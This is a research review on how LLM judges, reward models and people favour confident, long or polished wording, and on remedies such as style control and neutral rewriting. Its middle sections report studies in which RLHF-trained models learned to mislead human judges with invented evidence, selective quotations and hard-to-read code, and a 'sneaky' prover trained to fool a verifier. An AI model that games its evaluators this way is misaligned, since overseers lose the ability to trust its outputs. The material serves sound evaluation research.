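A reviewer could also reasonably take hedging as information, as McKenzie and colleagues argue for framing, because authors usually know the weak points of their experiments. In this experiment, though, the hedges came from the rewriting, so they gave no information about the research.

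*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confident wording causes LLM judges to make mistakes. It used pairs of responses in which people had preferred one. A language model rewrote the worse response to sound more certain and the better one to sound less certain. Among the pairs each judge had originally got right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the worse response in 5.9% after the rewriting, and Prometheus, a small model trained specifically to evaluate text, switched in 68.4%. Seven reward models switched in 6.3% to 28.1%.

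The lowest of these rates may be partly noise. Across all 12 biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to right. The higher rates are too large for noise to explain. They also fit an earlier result from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), in which every LLM judge tested, including GPT-4o, marked down answers that expressed uncertainty.

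No people reviewed the rewritten ICLR papers, so the experiment can't show whether human reviewers prefer confident wording more or less than these models do. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study reported fewer errors in assertive responses, which suggests that people may have a similar bias.

### What the reviews discussed

The written reviews give some evidence about engagement. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used another model, Gemma 4, to find each passage in which a review praised or criticised one of 16 aspects of a paper, such as methodology or novelty. For each aspect, they subtracted the number of critical passages from the number of positive ones.

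Comments on presentation changed most. Confident wording raised the balance of these comments by 0.29 per review compared with cautious wording, and native wording raised it by 0.16 compared with non-native wording. Reviews of confidently worded papers were also more favorable about methodology, theory and contribution, although the methods and results were the same.

The models' separate scores for clarity, soundness, significance and evidence show which judgments each style affected. Four of the six models gave native versions slightly higher scores for clarity, but not higher overall ratings. The economists in Feld and colleagues' study, by contrast, rated edited papers higher on overall quality. Confident wording had a broader effect. All six models gave confident papers higher scores for soundness, significance and evidence, but only three did so for clarity.

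These results show that wording changed what the reviews praised and criticised, but they don't reveal which claims the models checked, because a model can praise a method without testing any of its steps.

### Non-native writing as learners produce it

The finding about non-native English applies only to correct English. The non-native versions contained no errors like "In the study participated forty patients", and about two thirds of their sentences were identical to the originals, so the difference may have been too small to matter. To check this, the researchers told the models to put substantial weight on linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native version of 27% of papers and the non-native version of 4%, and three other models also significantly preferred native versions. These four models could evidently detect the difference but had mostly disregarded it under ordinary instructions.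 Qwen and GLM showed no significant preference even when told to consider style, so the test provides less evidence about them.

*Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) used emails written by learners of Japanese, such as requests for a deadline extension, and native speakers' rewrites with the same content. Each of 1,536 native speakers then read one email and rated its writer on five-point scales. Learners scored 1.11 points lower for fluency, 0.57 lower for qualities such as intelligence and competence, and 0.49 lower for qualities such as trustworthiness and warmth.

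Six language models, also given no information about the writers, rated the learners lower on all three scales. GPT-5.4's gap was 0.95 points for fluency and 0.62 for competence, close to the human figures. Most of the other gaps were smaller than the human raters' gaps. The models seldom mentioned competence in explaining their ratings, so an LLM judge's explanations might not reveal this kind of penalty.

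The email results suggest that LLM judges do respond to non-native writing when it differs more from native writing. But the emails were in Japanese, and the judges rated the writer rather than an argument. Orita and colleagues also acknowledge that the native rewrites may have differed slightly in register. Neither experiment tested whether typical second-language mistakes would lower an AI reviewer's rating of a scientific paper in English.

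### Length and complexity in research scores

Difficult prose may also raise AI models' scores more than it raises experts' scores. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) examined 99,277 articles that British universities submitted to a 2021 national research assessment. Three ChatGPT models scored each article from its title and abstract, and the study compared the average of the three scores with the experts' scores. It measured difficulty with the Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level, which uses the same two inputs as Flesch Reading Ease but gives higher numbers to harder text. The table shows how many of the 34 fields had a statistically significant correlation.

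| Relationship | ChatGPT scores | Expert scores |
|---|---|---|
| Harder abstracts scored higher | 23 fields | 9 fields |
| Harder abstracts scored lower | 1 field | 6 fields |
| Longer abstracts scored higher | 22 fields | 3 fields |
| Longer abstracts scored lower | 7 fields | 12 fields |

These correlations don't show that difficult wording caused higher scores, since advanced research may need more technical terms. The comparison with experts is also uneven because the experts' scores for individual articles no longer exist. Each article received its department's average instead, which weakens any correlation. A smaller sample did have individual scores, though these were Thelwall's own estimates rather than the official panel's. In clinical medicine, difficulty correlated at 0.33 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.12 with Thelwall's. ChatGPT was also given only the title and abstract, so their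 wording had more chance to affect its scores.

LLM judges do not all prefer longer text. ChatGPT gave longer abstracts lower scores in clinical medicine, where journals often set strict word limits. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five models preferred longer answers, Claude preferred concise ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

Rewording a text can raise or lower the score a model gives it, depending on what the model is asked to judge. In *Judging a Review by its Cover*, Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) had language models reword 674 human peer reviews while preserving their judgments. GPT-5-mini then scored both versions on 29 measures of content, and 23 of the scores changed significantly. Rewording raised one overall score by 5.6 points out of 100. On a different set of measures, which compared each review with one written by a person, it lowered the score for analytical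 depth by 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A correction that assumes LLM judges always favor polished text would therefore make some of these scores less accurate.

### Reward models without obvious errors to find

A reward model is also an automated judge, and it may be better at recognising errors than good style. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, mostly creative writing. The dataset excluded texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators had scored the texts for creativity and style. Four conventional reward models, which output only a score, agreed with the annotators' preference 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Reward models can reach 95% on a standard benchmark of more objective qualities, such as factual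 accuracy and following instructions.

Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect objective errors. The fall from 95% to 52.7% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as in their number of errors. One of the four models was built to judge mathematics. Two of the models have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying mistake, though leaving one of them out would raise the average only to 53.5%.

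The filter did not fully remove differences in length either. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840, so a preference for longer texts would probably have helped the reward models.

Models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing sometimes did better. One scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, but two others scored between 50% and 63%. General-purpose language models averaged 53.9%, so asking a capable model to judge style was not enough.

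Reward models with an accuracy near 50% may still have a strong preference about style that the annotators don't share. For example, a model that always chose the more ornate text would agree with the annotators half of the time if they preferred that text in half of the pairs.

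## What models learn to write when judges reward presentation

A judge's preference for a style matters more in training than in a single comparison, because repeated selection can turn even a modest preference into a style the model uses consistently.

### How selection amplifies a small bias

Suppose a judge's reward for an answer is

reward = Q + bS

where Q is the quality of the content, S is how strongly the answer shows a style the judge likes, and b is the reward for one unit of style. Assume that quality and style each follow a bell curve with a mean of zero, that their standard deviations are σQ and σS, and that they are independent. A model writes n answers to one question, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning is more complicated than this "best-of-n" selection, but it also favors whatever raises the score.

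The rewards then follow a bell curve too, with standard deviation

σR = √(σQ² + b²σS²)

The highest of n rewards is on average mₙ standard deviations above the mean, where mₙ is about 0.56 for two answers, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000. The winner's expected reward is therefore mₙσR. Quality and style contribute to it in proportion to their shares of the variance, σQ²/σR² and b²σS²/σR². Multiplying by these shares, and dividing the second part by b to turn reward back into units of style, gives

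expected gain in quality = mₙσQ² / σR

expected gain in style = mₙbσS² / σR

With n = 16, b = 0.5, and standard deviations of 1 for quality and 2 for style, σR is √(1 + 0.25 × 4) ≈ 1.41. Quality rises by 1.77 × 1/1.41 ≈ 1.25 and style by 1.77 × 0.5 × 4/1.41 ≈ 2.5, so each rises by about 1.25 of its own standard deviations. The reward rises by 1.25 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.5. Half of that gain comes from style, because the judge gives a unit of style half the weight of a unit of quality but the answers vary twice as much in style. If the judge had ignored style, quality would have risen by 1.77 instead of 1.25.

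Style's share of the gain is b²σS²/σR², which doesn't depend on the number of answers, n. Choosing from more answers increases the gains in both quality and style. With 1,000 answers, each would rise by about 2.3 standard deviations.

With b = 0.1, style would account for only 4% of the gain. But if the question is so hard for the model that its answers barely differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.2, style would again account for half of the gain and rise by 1.25 standard deviations. A weak bias therefore has the most influence when the model can't improve the quality of its answers much, or when the judge can't detect the improvement.

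Quality never falls in this model because it is independent of style. If well-written answers also tended to be better, as Graham argues, a correlation of 0.5 between style and quality would raise the quality gain in the first example from 1.25 to 1.53. A correlation of −0.5 would reduce it to 0.88.

### Length as the first well-studied case

An early example of this came from raters' preference for longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on three sets of preferences. They grouped its answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and compared rewards within each group before and after reinforcement learning to see how much of the gain in reward remained between answers of similar length.

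| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human raters | Votes on a technical forum | Generated automatically |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after normal training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
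| Win rate of the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The win rates compare the trained model with the model before reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from writing longer answers. Length mattered less on Stack, possibly because answers there were already close to the maximum length when training began.

To train on length alone, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward at a target length. The resulting models won about as often as normally trained ones. Picking the longest of eight answers from the model before this training helped only on Stack, even though on WebGPT and RLCD those answers were longer than the length-trained models' answers, so the training must have changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the earlier model prevented repetitive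 padding and led the model to add description. Without the penalty, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%.

Some of the amplification happened before any selection. In all three datasets, raters or voters favored the longer answer only slightly more often than not, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. On WebGPT, the correlation was 0.72, and the reward model predicted the raters' choices only 61.5% of the time. A reward model that detects little else that raters like may rely heavily on length.

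AI models simulating human annotators decided the win rates, and these models may themselves favor long answers. The results therefore show that rewarding length can produce most of the apparent benefit of RLHF for small models from 2023 under this kind of evaluation. They leave open whether people would have found the longer answers better.

### More convincing without being more correct

Models may also learn to hide their mistakes from the people who judge them, which would be more serious than learning to write longer answers, since length is easy to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about stories as well as programming problems. For each story question, a model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The study used two reward models for this task, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena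 and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because people checking such code in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the story answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The story judges had three minutes per question and could consult the story, which was usually too long to read in that time. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

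| Task and source of reward | Change in how often people approved the output (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, votes on Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column compares cases in which the models were wrong both before and after training, so the trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. The judges used the full three minutes on the story questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

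Training changed much more than the models' wording. The trained models invented more plausible evidence, picked quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer, and contradicted themselves less often. Their incorrect programs had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to read, so the students had to rely on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Because difficult code helped to hide errors, the reward in this task favored less readable programs.

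When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, approval of wrong answers rose much less. They concluded that the flawed reward had taught the models to exploit people's weaknesses.

Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models did not receive the stories. When Chandna et al. reran the original setup, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time and to argue for it.

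In terms of the selection model, the answers could hardly vary in quality, so almost all of the gain had to come from how convincing they were. Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, but used full stories and a newer model that reasoned before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

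The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the models on the programming task. People in the original experiment did approve more wrong answers, so the experiment still shows what can happen when neither the model nor the source of its reward has the information to find the truth. According to the critique, the original researchers defended the missing information as part of a realistic evaluation. Human overseers do often lack information, but a developer would normally give the model the whole text.

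### Rewarding answers that a weaker checker can follow

Rewarding only correctness can make a model's solutions harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, rewarded a model only for getting the right answers to grade-school math problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

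The researchers then trained for solutions that were easy to check. In each round, a small model called the verifier learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. A much larger model, the prover, was then trained in two roles. It received the highest reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with incorrect solutions in its "sneaky" role. Solutions from both roles were added to the verifier's training data for the next round, so it could learn from the ones that had fooled it.

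Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people checked its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those from before training and were correct much more often. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. In a pilot study with design flaws, the sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot.

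Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. In early rounds, the prover learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes, and the share of correct solutions eventually fell below 20%. Quality can therefore fall while the reward rises, which cannot happen in the simple selection model. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions.

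The main method requires known answers to the training problems, and the researchers tested it only on school math. It also failed when the verifier was extremely weak or as large as the prover. Within those limits, it helped people tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Rewarding solutions that merely seem clear would not guarantee that improvement.

### When more persuasive models help judges

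Training a model to persuade can make judges more accurate. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Ansh Radhakrishnan in which training made AI debaters more convincing and AI judges more accurate. They also cite a study by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in which debate between people did not help human judges who had little time.

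The selection model can explain why an opponent matters. Suppose each side in a debate uses the most persuasive of 16 arguments, and style adds a standard deviation of 0.5 to persuasiveness on both sides. The strength of the evidence has a standard deviation of 1 for the true side, which has more good evidence to find, and 0.5 for the false side. By the formula mₙσR, the true side gains 1.97 and the false side 1.25. If the sides started level, the true side's lead of about 0.7 would give it a 67% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula. A consultant arguing for the false answer would also gain 1.25, but the judge would hear no opposing argument.

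The numbers in this example are invented, and style still reduces the true side's lead, which would be about 0.9 without it. The lead would disappear if the false side could make up evidence as good as the true side's, as some of the models in the experiment by Wen and colleagues tried to do. The verified quotations in the debates by Khan and colleagues made fabrication harder. Khan and colleagues' result therefore applies when both sides become more persuasive, the true side has more to say, and the judge can check some of the evidence.

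### The writing style of post-trained models

Several studies from 2026 look at smaller habits of style. "Post-training" is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to continue text, including training it to imitate good answers and to learn from preferences.

The clearest case of a reward creating a verbal habit comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which reports that the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced much of this to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers with these words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

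During training, mentions of goblins also became more common in answers without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the models' answers then became training examples for later models, which could strengthen the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the examples, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. The case shows how a habit can grow and spread, but it is little evidence of what human overseers like, because the reward was for playfulness.

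Antithesis, which sets a claim against a rejected alternative, has more to do with how arguments are written. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, measured how often papers on natural language processing (NLP) use one form of it, the phrase "rather than". The rate rose from 0.13 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. First drafts that GPT-6-sol wrote from the titles and abstracts of 2026 papers used the phrase 2.24 times per 1,000 words.

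Raters seem to like the phrase "rather than". In two datasets of human preferences, responses containing it had 37% and 24% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for length. In two datasets rated by GPT-4 models, the increases were 9% and about zero. Because the responses also differed in other ways, the researchers had four reward models score 424 sentences in three versions: as written, without the "rather than" clause, and with a clause of similar length that made no contrast. All four models gave the original sentences the highest scores on average. For the model with the largest difference, the original clause added 2.46 points and the replacement added 1.33, so extra length explained about half of the gain. The other half could come from the contrast or from what the clause said.

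A rater who compares single responses may also miss the cost of repetition. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which papers the sentences came from, found 11.5% and 8.3% of the 2026 uses annoying. With eight uses in a paper, a reader who finds each one annoying with probability 0.115 has a 62% chance of being annoyed at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.115)⁸ ≈ 0.62

Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that learning from preferences caused the rise, but their most direct test does not support this. They compared versions of Tülu 3, an open model, from different stages of post-training. The phrase was uncommon at every stage and did not become more frequent after the model learned from preferences. The sample was small, and commercial developers may use different data. Raters and reward models favor the construction, and commercial models use it heavily, but nobody has yet shown that the preference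 caused the heavy use.

Researchers have since developed corrections for length, but developers may find it hard to remove a habit that can take several forms. When GPT-6-sol revised its versions of the 2026 papers, its use of "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94.

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the overall style of models' writing before and after post-training. They gave both versions the same human-written openings and kept continuations of similar length. The post-trained models' text shared fewer exact word sequences with a large collection of older human writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' text and 9.2% of the text from models before post-training.

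To locate the style inside a model, Anand and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity while it wrote and subtracted the average for its version from before post-training. Suppressing the resulting pattern cut Pangram's detection rate by at least 73 percentage points for 8 of 11 models, while suppressing random patterns did not have this effect. Much of the recognisable style in those 8 models therefore depends on one pattern. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it does not show how much of the style came from judges' preferences.

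Post-training can also remove a habit. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays by twelve models. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per 1,000 words, while Meta's Llama models used none. One of the Llama models had used 0.49 before post-training. Freeburg proposes that raters' preferences explain such differences but does not test this.

### Rewording an argument or choosing a different one

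A model rewarded for presentation can raise its score by describing its evidence more clearly or by choosing evidence that makes a better sentence. Suppose it argues that a bridge needs repairs, and it has a table of corrosion measurements and a report that a piece of concrete once fell on a car. It could learn to describe the measurements in clearer prose, and the judge would still get them. But if it learns to talk about the car instead, the judge may never see the measurements, which are the stronger evidence, and editing the prose afterwards would not bring them back.

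Selection rewards a model both for wording its arguments well and for picking arguments that are easier to write well. Style in the first worked example had a variance of 4. Suppose that 1 of this comes from which argument the model picks and 3 from how it words the argument. The choice of argument would then account for a quarter of the gain in style, or about 0.6 of the 2.5 units. Both kinds of improvement earn the same reward, so a developer could not use the scores to tell them apart.

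None of these training studies separates changes in wording from changes in content. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the models clearly chose different evidence, but their wording changed as well. In the experiments on length, the longer answers may have contained more information. The reward-model test of "rather than" comes closer because most of the sentence stays fixed. However, the "rather than" clause adds a claim about the rejected alternative, and the test measures what reward models prefer, not what a language model learns to write.

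Anand and colleagues used identical openings, but the models could continue them with different content. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) follows one family of models through the stages of post-training and reports that their fiction became less varied in theme and emotion as well as style. This suggests that post-training can change what a model writes about, though the finding concerns fiction and may not apply to arguments.

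Kirchner and colleagues propose, but have not tested, training one model to solve problems and a second to turn its solutions into clear explanations. The first model would then not have to write clearly, but the second could still leave out an awkward step.

An experiment could separate the effect of training on a model's choice of arguments from its effect on their wording. Researchers would collect arguments from the model before and after training on judges' preferences, and another writer would restate them all in the same plain style, keeping every claim and piece of evidence. Training had changed which arguments the model chose if judges still preferred the later ones, and had mainly changed the prose if they preferred them only in the original wording. The questions would need known answers, because a model that learned to choose better evidence would also win more often.

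## Ways to separate wording from substance

Restating every argument in the same plain style would help researchers study training and might protect judges from presentation bias in everyday use. Other remedies correct the votes statistically, change the judge's task, warn or train the judge, or help the writer.

### Style control

Style control leaves the judges alone and adjusts their votes afterwards. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

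logit P(A beats B) = qA − qB + b(xA − xB)

The logit of a probability P is log(P / (1 − P)), which is 0 when P is 50% and about 0.405 when P is 60%. Here qA and qB are the ratings of models A and B, x is a feature of their answers, such as length, and b is the weight that voters seem to give it. A comparison site estimates the ratings and b together from all its votes, then ranks the models by q.

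Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* describes the version that Arena introduced in 2024, which divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. Twenty extra tokens count for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40.

Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a rating gap of 0.405, and A's answers are one standard deviation longer on this measure. The estimate of b for length from Arena's 2024 votes was 0.249. Subtracting that leaves a gap of 0.156, so A should win about 54% of votes between answers of equal length. The result depends heavily on b. Huang and colleagues estimated values of 0.169 and 0.394 from their two rounds of votes, which would put A's share at 56% and 50% respectively.

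The regression can separate b from the ratings because the same model's answers vary in length. If A does better against B when its answers are longer than usual, the estimate of b goes up. But longer answers may do better because they contain more. Suppose voters don't care about length and prefer answers with more correct points. Each point takes 50 words and adds 0.2 to the logit. A usually makes two more points than B, so its answers are 100 words longer and it wins 60% of votes. A regression that includes word count but not the number of points will estimate that every 50 words add 0.2 and attribute A's whole lead to length. It will then give the two models equal ratings, even though A's answers are better.

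Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better. Waiting time raises the same difficulty. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users of the company's comparison site preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with careful thought. Models that reason at length before answering are slower, but they also did better on difficult questions. Correcting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh, and the same model without extended thinking from second to fourth. The correction may have removed some of the benefit of the extra reasoning.

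A single value of b also has to cover every kind of question. When Zilinskas and colleagues sorted French votes by task, a one-standard-deviation advantage in code blocks went with 13% higher odds of winning on coding questions and 6% lower odds on writing tasks. These opposite effects may explain why code blocks made no clear difference across all tasks, although the researchers sorted the questions with simple, unvalidated keyword rules. They recommend publishing the corrected and uncorrected rankings side by side, so that readers can see how much a model's position depends on presentation without the site having to decide how much of that is bias.

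Style control can also correct too little, because it adjusts only for features that someone has counted. Arena later added tone and emojis, but counting tokens or headers doesn't measure whether a sentence is quotable or unidiomatic. The regression also can't recover what voters missed, such as a factual error they overlooked because the tone was confident, since their votes contain no record of it.

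### Rewriting both sides in one style

A developer could have a language model rewrite both arguments in the same neutral style before the judge reads them. If the rewriting worked perfectly, the judge could not favor either side for its wording.

The closest evidence comes from AI judges, which tend to favor their own responses. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in a pair in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous. Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference score fell from 2.0% to 1.4% with the attractive style and 1.2% with the humorous one. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 8.4% to 7.2% and 5.9%, respectively. More than half of the bias remained in every case, so the judges may also have been favoring their own content. Neither style was neutral, and the experiment doesn't show how people would respond.

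Rewriting can easily change what an argument claims. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) prints the instructions it used to remove signs of authorship from sentences in peer reviews. One prompt required a model to preserve the criticism fully but use no modal hedges, such as "may". A model can't always do both, because removing "may" from "The gain may come from the larger dataset" makes the claim stronger. Another prompt banned recommendations, so a request for ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes) became "Ablation experiments are absent from the paper." It also limited each sentence to 18 words, which could force out a condition or an exception. These losses matter less for detecting who contributed an idea, which was the study's purpose, than they would for judging whether a claim is true.

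To check a rewrite, one person could list every claim in the original, noting whom it covers, how large the effect is, how certain the author is and under what conditions it holds. Someone who has not seen the original would make the same kind of list from the rewrite. Comparing the two lists would show which claims or qualifications the rewrite dropped or added. In the earlier example of a drug that halved the risk of stroke in patients over 70, the lists would differ if the rewrite left out the patients' age.

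A model can do some of this checking. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gives prompts for rewriting two different answers in the same style, with tags around the essential part of each. It also gives prompts for checking that the tags contain the essential part and that the two texts are identical outside them. This is practical for short answers but less so for long arguments, where nearly every sentence has essential content.

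Authors can also check rewrites, as the economics students did after their papers were edited. In a debate, each side could object to the rewrite of its own case, although a dishonest debater might use objections to restore persuasive wording.

If a rewriting model drops or changes only 1% of claims, an argument with 20 claims has an 18% chance of losing or changing at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). At 5%, the chance is 64%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why checking a few sentences is not enough.

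The rewriting model also has its own style. Anand and colleagues found that detectors easily recognise the writing of post-trained models. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) studied how models change personal narratives. When asked only to "rewrite" a text, models shifted its measured features by 1.16 standard deviations on average, about as much as when asked to improve it (1.11). Asking them to keep the writer's voice reduced the shift to 0.76.

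A recognisable style is not a serious problem if both sides get the same one. It is worse if the rewriting model treats the sides differently. It might repair muddled reasoning for only one side, shorten an argument because it is unfamiliar, or more faithfully preserve the arguments of a debater built on the same underlying model. Developers could test for this by having the model rewrite polished and awkward versions of an argument with the same content, then showing each result to different judges. If judges still preferred the version that started out polished, the rewriting would have either kept some of the original wording's advantage or lost content from the awkward version.

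### Numbered claims and checklists

A judge can still skip claims after style control or rewriting. To address this, developers can split the argument into numbered claims and have the judge record a decision on each, such as "accept", "reject" or "could not check", with a reason. The judge then has to consider the plain claims as well as the striking ones. Developers also get a record, missing from most preference data, of which claims the judge engaged with.

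Checking every claim leaves less time for each one. In the earlier example, a judge had time to check two of eight claims, and quotable wording elsewhere cut the chance of finding the flaw from 25% to 16%. If the judge spread the same time over all eight, the chance would depend on how often a brief look reveals the flaw. Numbering the claims would beat letting the wording steer the judge if a brief look worked more than 16% of the time, and would beat checking two at random if it worked more than 25% of the time. For flaws that take longer to find, the judge would do better to pick two claims at random, so that wording can't affect the choice, and check them fully.

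Numbering works less well when the flaw lies between claims. Consider this argument:

1. The city lowered its speed limit in March.
2. Accidents fell by 20% between March and June.
3. The lower limit prevented accidents.

A judge can confirm the first two claims from public records and may then accept the third because it seems to follow. But accidents might fall every spring as the ice melts, and no numbered claim mentions the season. The list should therefore include questions about whether each conclusion follows and what the argument has left out. Challengers on ChangeMyView raised both kinds of objection more often than they called a sentence false. Whoever splits the argument can also influence the verdict by leaving a doubtful assumption inside a larger claim.

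Legal scholars have proposed similar aids for courts. In *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making*, Wistrich and Rachlinski (2017) include scripts, checklists and tests that list several factors among their remedies for bias. A judge who must consider each factor is meant to rely less on a first impression. They had proposed the same aids with a colleague in 2007, drawing on evidence from medicine. Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues (2006), in *Diagnostic Omission Errors in Acute Paediatric Practice*, found that a computer system that reminded doctors of possible diagnoses reduced unsafe diagnostic workups from 45.2% to 32.7%. But in 2007 the legal scholars also acknowledged that judges sometimes use only a few of the listed factors, and that rigid lists can prevent judges from adapting to a case.

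Itemized scoring identified the better legal work less reliably than direct choice in *JudgmentBench*, a test with 51 lawyers. The lawyers assessed work that a model had written at three levels of quality, either scoring each output against a detailed rubric or choosing the better of two. The higher-quality output got the better rubric score in 54.2% of comparisons, counting ties as half, while lawyers choosing directly picked it in 66.9%. Rubric scoring also took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes per evaluation compared with 1.9 for direct choice. On about three quarters of the individual criteria, the two outputs in a comparison got the same score.

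However, length may explain much of the success of the lawyers' direct choices. When the researchers made the weaker output the longer one, the lawyers chose the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. If length helped either output equally, they would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time when both were the same length. That is close to the rubric's 54.2%, though the two figures come from different sets of comparisons. Rubrics may have looked worse partly because they gave less weight to length, or to the useful analysis that can come with it.

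A simpler kind of checklist scores each quality separately. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models*, found that judges rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. They proposed separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and language. Separate scoring improved LLM judges' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but made no significant difference for crowdworkers.

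In *Judging the Judges*, one method gave the model a rubric, had it reason step by step, and had it judge each pair in both orders. This raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Higher agreement does not prove that a judge is less biased, because people may share the bias. In this study, though, people seemed to favor formatting less than most of the models did. On 30 pairs with the same content, two annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

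### Warnings, time and training

The evidence that warning judges about the bias works is weak, though it would take less effort. A warning seemed to help listeners discount a mild accent but not a heavy one, and warnings about rhyme had mixed results. In the detective debates, judges who spotted the side with more rhetoric were no better at finding the culprit.

Professional judges also struggle to disregard what they have heard. Wistrich and Rachlinski review experiments in which judges had to ignore evidence they had ruled inadmissible. With one notable exception, the judges could not. In another experiment, administrative law judges set damages for a secretary who had been wrongly fired. The median award was $6,250, but it rose to $50,000 when she mentioned that a plaintiff on television had received $415,300. A separate group of appellate judges agreed this remark was inadmissible, and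 87% thought admitting it would have been harmless. These experiments involve irrelevant information, so they are only indirect evidence about irrelevant wording.

A specific warning does not always work either. Wistrich and Rachlinski describe a version of the bat-and-ball problem with a printed hint that the answer is not 10 cents. Most undergraduates still answered 10 cents.

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) offers a more detailed warning for LLM judges assessing research ideas. An added program identifies features of the writing style and gives the judge guidance on controlling for them. A similar program could point out rhetoric that people often miss, but it would need testing on human readers.

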